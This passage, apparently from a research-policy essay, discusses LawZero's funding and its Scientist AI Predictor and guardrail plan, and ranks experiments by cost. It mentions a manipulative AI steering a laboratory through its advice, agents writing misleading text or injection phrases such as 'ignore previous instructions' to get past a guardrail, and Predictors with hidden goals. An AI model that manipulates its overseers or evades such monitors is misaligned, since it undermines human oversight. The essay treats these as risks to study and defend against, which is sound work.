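- Security would have to protect the model and also the knowledge of what it can do, because rivals work harder on something they know is possible. States or terrorists could ask for weapon designs from an imagined world.
- Staff could probably trust a forecast that a new AI would ruin the world, but not a forecast that all would be well. Forecasts a few days ahead might be safe enough to plan with.
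- The laboratory would take few unusual actions on the model's advice. Each one makes the world look stranger, which raises the probability that a predictor gives to a manipulative AI being at work.

The laboratory must do all this quickly enough to reduce the danger from everyone else. Little of this planning needs a powerful model, so laboratories could start now.

### LawZero's money and plan

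LawZero started with philanthropic grants. It had US$30 million at its launch in June 2025 and later passed US$35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. In September 2026 the Canadian and German governments offered much more. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that LawZero has secured C$300 million, but LawZero (2026) describes the commitment in its press release as "up to" that sum. According to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*, Canada is to give C$150 million and Germany €100 million (more than C$160 million).

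The money is for researchers, a Berlin office and dedicated computers in Canada, which LawZero will set up with the data centre companies Hypertec and 5C. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reports that LawZero had about 40 staff in July and hoped for 100 within a year and well over 300 later. If each employee cost C$200,000 a year, a staff of 300 would use a fifth of the government money every year, before computing costs.

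LawZero's public descriptions of its goal differ in emphasis. In its press release, LawZero promises "a fundamentally new form" of AI. In July, Catherine Saine, its vice-president of development and operations, told Patriquin that the immediate goal was a guardrail tool that attaches to existing models. She hoped to work with companies such as Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, and said a wholly new model might come at the end. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, a favourable magazine article from November, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The guardrail would watch the actions of systems such as Claude and Gemini. LawZero also expects the Predictor to help scientists propose and weigh hypotheses.

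The formal safety argument covers only part of this plan. It assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice, but blocking an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records could do more harm than letting it finish. Bengio and colleagues say that situations where abstaining carries its own risk need separate analysis, and that a guardrail for agents needs a cautious action to fall back on. The argument also covers only one Predictor at a time and leaves out adversarial queries, although an agent trying to get past a guardrail could benefit from writing misleading text. Bengio and colleagues expect contextualization to help, since the Predictor would treat "ignore previous instructions" as something the agent wrote and not as an order. An attack on the labelling program itself could still succeed.

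Selling a guardrail would also create pressure to break the training rules. Most companies would compare two deployed versions and keep the one that missed fewer harms. Consequence invariance forbids this, though LawZero may compare versions on a fixed set of tests. Outsiders could still publish scores for the guardrail's forecasts, which would give the public its first direct evidence of how well the method works.

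### Paying for Scientist AI before the evidence exists

The best argument for funding Scientist AI early is that experiments on downloaded models can't settle whether its premises hold. That requires training a Predictor from scratch, so someone has to fund the work before anyone knows the answer. Hiring, computing contracts and a labelling program also take years, so a funder who waits for proof may get it too late. Some of the spending would be useful even if the central idea failed. For example, a large corpus with reliable source labels would improve the conditioning route.

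Critics can reply that an agenda without a trained system is hard to refute. Its defenders can say that Llama's stubborn false beliefs don't count against it because the warnings came after pre-training, and that the failures of truth probes don't count because those models had no factual syntax. They can also say that a fine-tuned model that misbehaved started from the wrong weights, or that a small model's failure might be due to its size. Each defense is reasonable, but together they rule out almost every result researchers can get today as evidence against the method. The safety theorem doesn't help much, since nobody can compute its bound.

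Bengio and colleagues propose experiments that could prove them wrong, and LawZero promotes these alongside the theorem. A funder could go further by releasing money in stages, on conditions written down beforehand. For example, LawZero could agree that the truth-variable models must beat the labelled models on the poisoned lakes by at least 7 points at two of three model sizes. Seven points is about the smallest gap that a test with eight models per group would reliably detect. If the truth-variable models failed, the next payment would go to source labels. The work could then start before the evidence exists, and the funder could still stop it if the results were poor.

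### Base models, computing and clean text

Experiments on conditioning need base models, which only a few developers supply. The developers of Qwen, Llama and Gemma have all published base models. The developers of Olmo publish a version from every stage of training, which makes Olmo the best suited to these experiments. The companies behind the leading closed models rarely share their base models. An open developer could stop releasing base models with its next version, so researchers should run comparisons that need matched pairs while they can, and keep copies of the models.

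Training small models from scratch costs little compared with LawZero's budget. The table below estimates the compute needed to train the 24 models for the invented-world comparison. The last row uses the figures for Tice and colleagues' models, and the other rows assume that compute grows roughly in proportion to parameters times tokens. The price of C$3 per GPU-hour and the two smaller token counts are also assumptions. The first row assumes that small runs use their hardware a tenth as efficiently.

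| Parameters | Training tokens | GPU-hours per model | GPU-hours for 24 models | Cost of 24 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 million | 5 billion | 23 | 550 | C$1,600 |
| 3 billion | 100 billion | 1,600 | 38,000 | C$114,000 |
| 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 20,000 | 480,000 | C$1.4 million |

Even the last row comes to less than half of 1% of the governments' commitment. At the smallest size, the researchers' salaries would cost far more than the computing.

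Clean text is harder to assess. Recent web pages contain a growing amount of chatbot writing, and nobody can measure the share accurately, since detectors make mistakes and people edit what chatbots draft. Even a small share can matter, as it did when Tice and colleagues added stories about well-behaved AIs to their training text. The conditioning route also requires the model to predict human authors. If chatbots wrote a third of recent articles on some subject, a prompt that gave no clue about its author would lead a good predictor to imitate a chatbot about a third of the time. Archives from before the first chatbots will stay clean, but they become more outdated each year.

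### An ordering rule

A simple rule for ordering experiments is to estimate

(chance that the result changes a decision × resources the decision controls) / cost

and run the experiments with the highest values first. An experiment that informs both routes can change more decisions, which raises its value. If two experiments come out close, the one whose opportunity will pass should go first. The inputs are guesses, but the rule still exposes large differences. Suppose two researchers spend a year on small models, at a cost of about C$400,000. If their result has a 10% chance of redirecting C$30 million of LawZero's money, the expected amount redirected is C$3 million, over seven times the cost.

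By this rule, the calibration comparison between a base model and its post-trained version comes before any of the four designs in the previous section. It needs no training, it informs both routes, and it may become impossible if developers stop releasing base models.

| Design | Main extra cost | Decision it could change | Will the chance pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented world where most sources are wrong | 24 small models, 550 GPU-hours | Whether LawZero needs truth variables or only source labels | Slowly, as LawZero commits to a full-size system |
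| Stewards who warn against their own replacement | 48 more small models, 1,100 GPU-hours | Whether developers should label or remove text about AIs | No |
| Pretrained models compared with random weights | 16 more small models, 360 GPU-hours | Whether LawZero can build its first guardrail from an existing model | Yes, probably during 2027 |
| Questions that experts got wrong | Two models the size of talkie, 36,000 GPU-hours, and nearly 400 questions | Whether conditioning's human ceiling matters in practice | Quickly for recent discoveries, never for text from before 1931 |

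The first three designs are cheap to run together because they share models. The stewards experiment already trains the labelled and truth-variable models from random weights that the comparison of starting points needs, and its plain-text models can serve as the pretrained starting points. Together, the three designs need about 88 small models and 2,000 GPU-hours, or roughly C$6,000, plus the controls.

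The test in the invented world should come before any large search for Predictors with hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler safety result for readers who doubt that training keeps dangerous Predictors rare. As the Predictor approaches the posterior, the guarded system becomes as safe as one that uses the posterior itself. This result requires an accurate Predictor and a guardrail that would be adequate with perfect probabilities. If the truth variables fail in a small world with known answers, the result loses its support, and showing that dangerous Predictors are rare would matter little because nobody would want to use the Predictor.

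The expert-error questions come last because they are slow to write and because a single pair of models can't show how much of a difference is due to chance. Historians could start collecting cases at any time, since the older text won't change.

### Short and long timelines

The order also depends on when AI systems will be able to do most AI research. If that is two or three years away, LawZero is unlikely to have trained a leading-scale Predictor from scratch in time, so the useful questions are about tools that developers can attach to existing models and how to label text for the next ordinary training run. If it is fifteen years away, today's models will be obsolete long before then, so results that hold across model sizes are more useful than results about any particular model.

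| Order | Two or three years | Fifteen years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calibration before and after post-training | Calibration before and after post-training |
| 2 | Pretrained models compared with random weights | Invented world, at several sizes up to billions of parameters |
| 3 | Invented world, at small sizes | Stewards, with every control |
| 4 | Stewards, with the remaining controls | Questions that experts got wrong |
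| 5 | Questions that experts got wrong, if anyone has time | Pretrained models compared with random weights |

If time is short, LawZero should also test its guardrail against an ordinary model fine-tuned to flag harmful actions, since customers could use that instead. Laboratories that plan to use predictors for safety research should write their rules for prompts and security now. If there is more time, conditioning is somewhat less appealing because its ceiling will eventually matter, and the case for building a Predictor from scratch is stronger.

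Funders who don't know which timeline to expect could start with the calibration comparison, then train the 24 models whose text includes the stewards' letters and the 16 that start from pretrained weights. Training these 40 models would take about 900 GPU-hours, and the results would answer the questions about starting points and the lakes. If the timeline turned out to be long, 24 of them would also be the first step in the longer programme.
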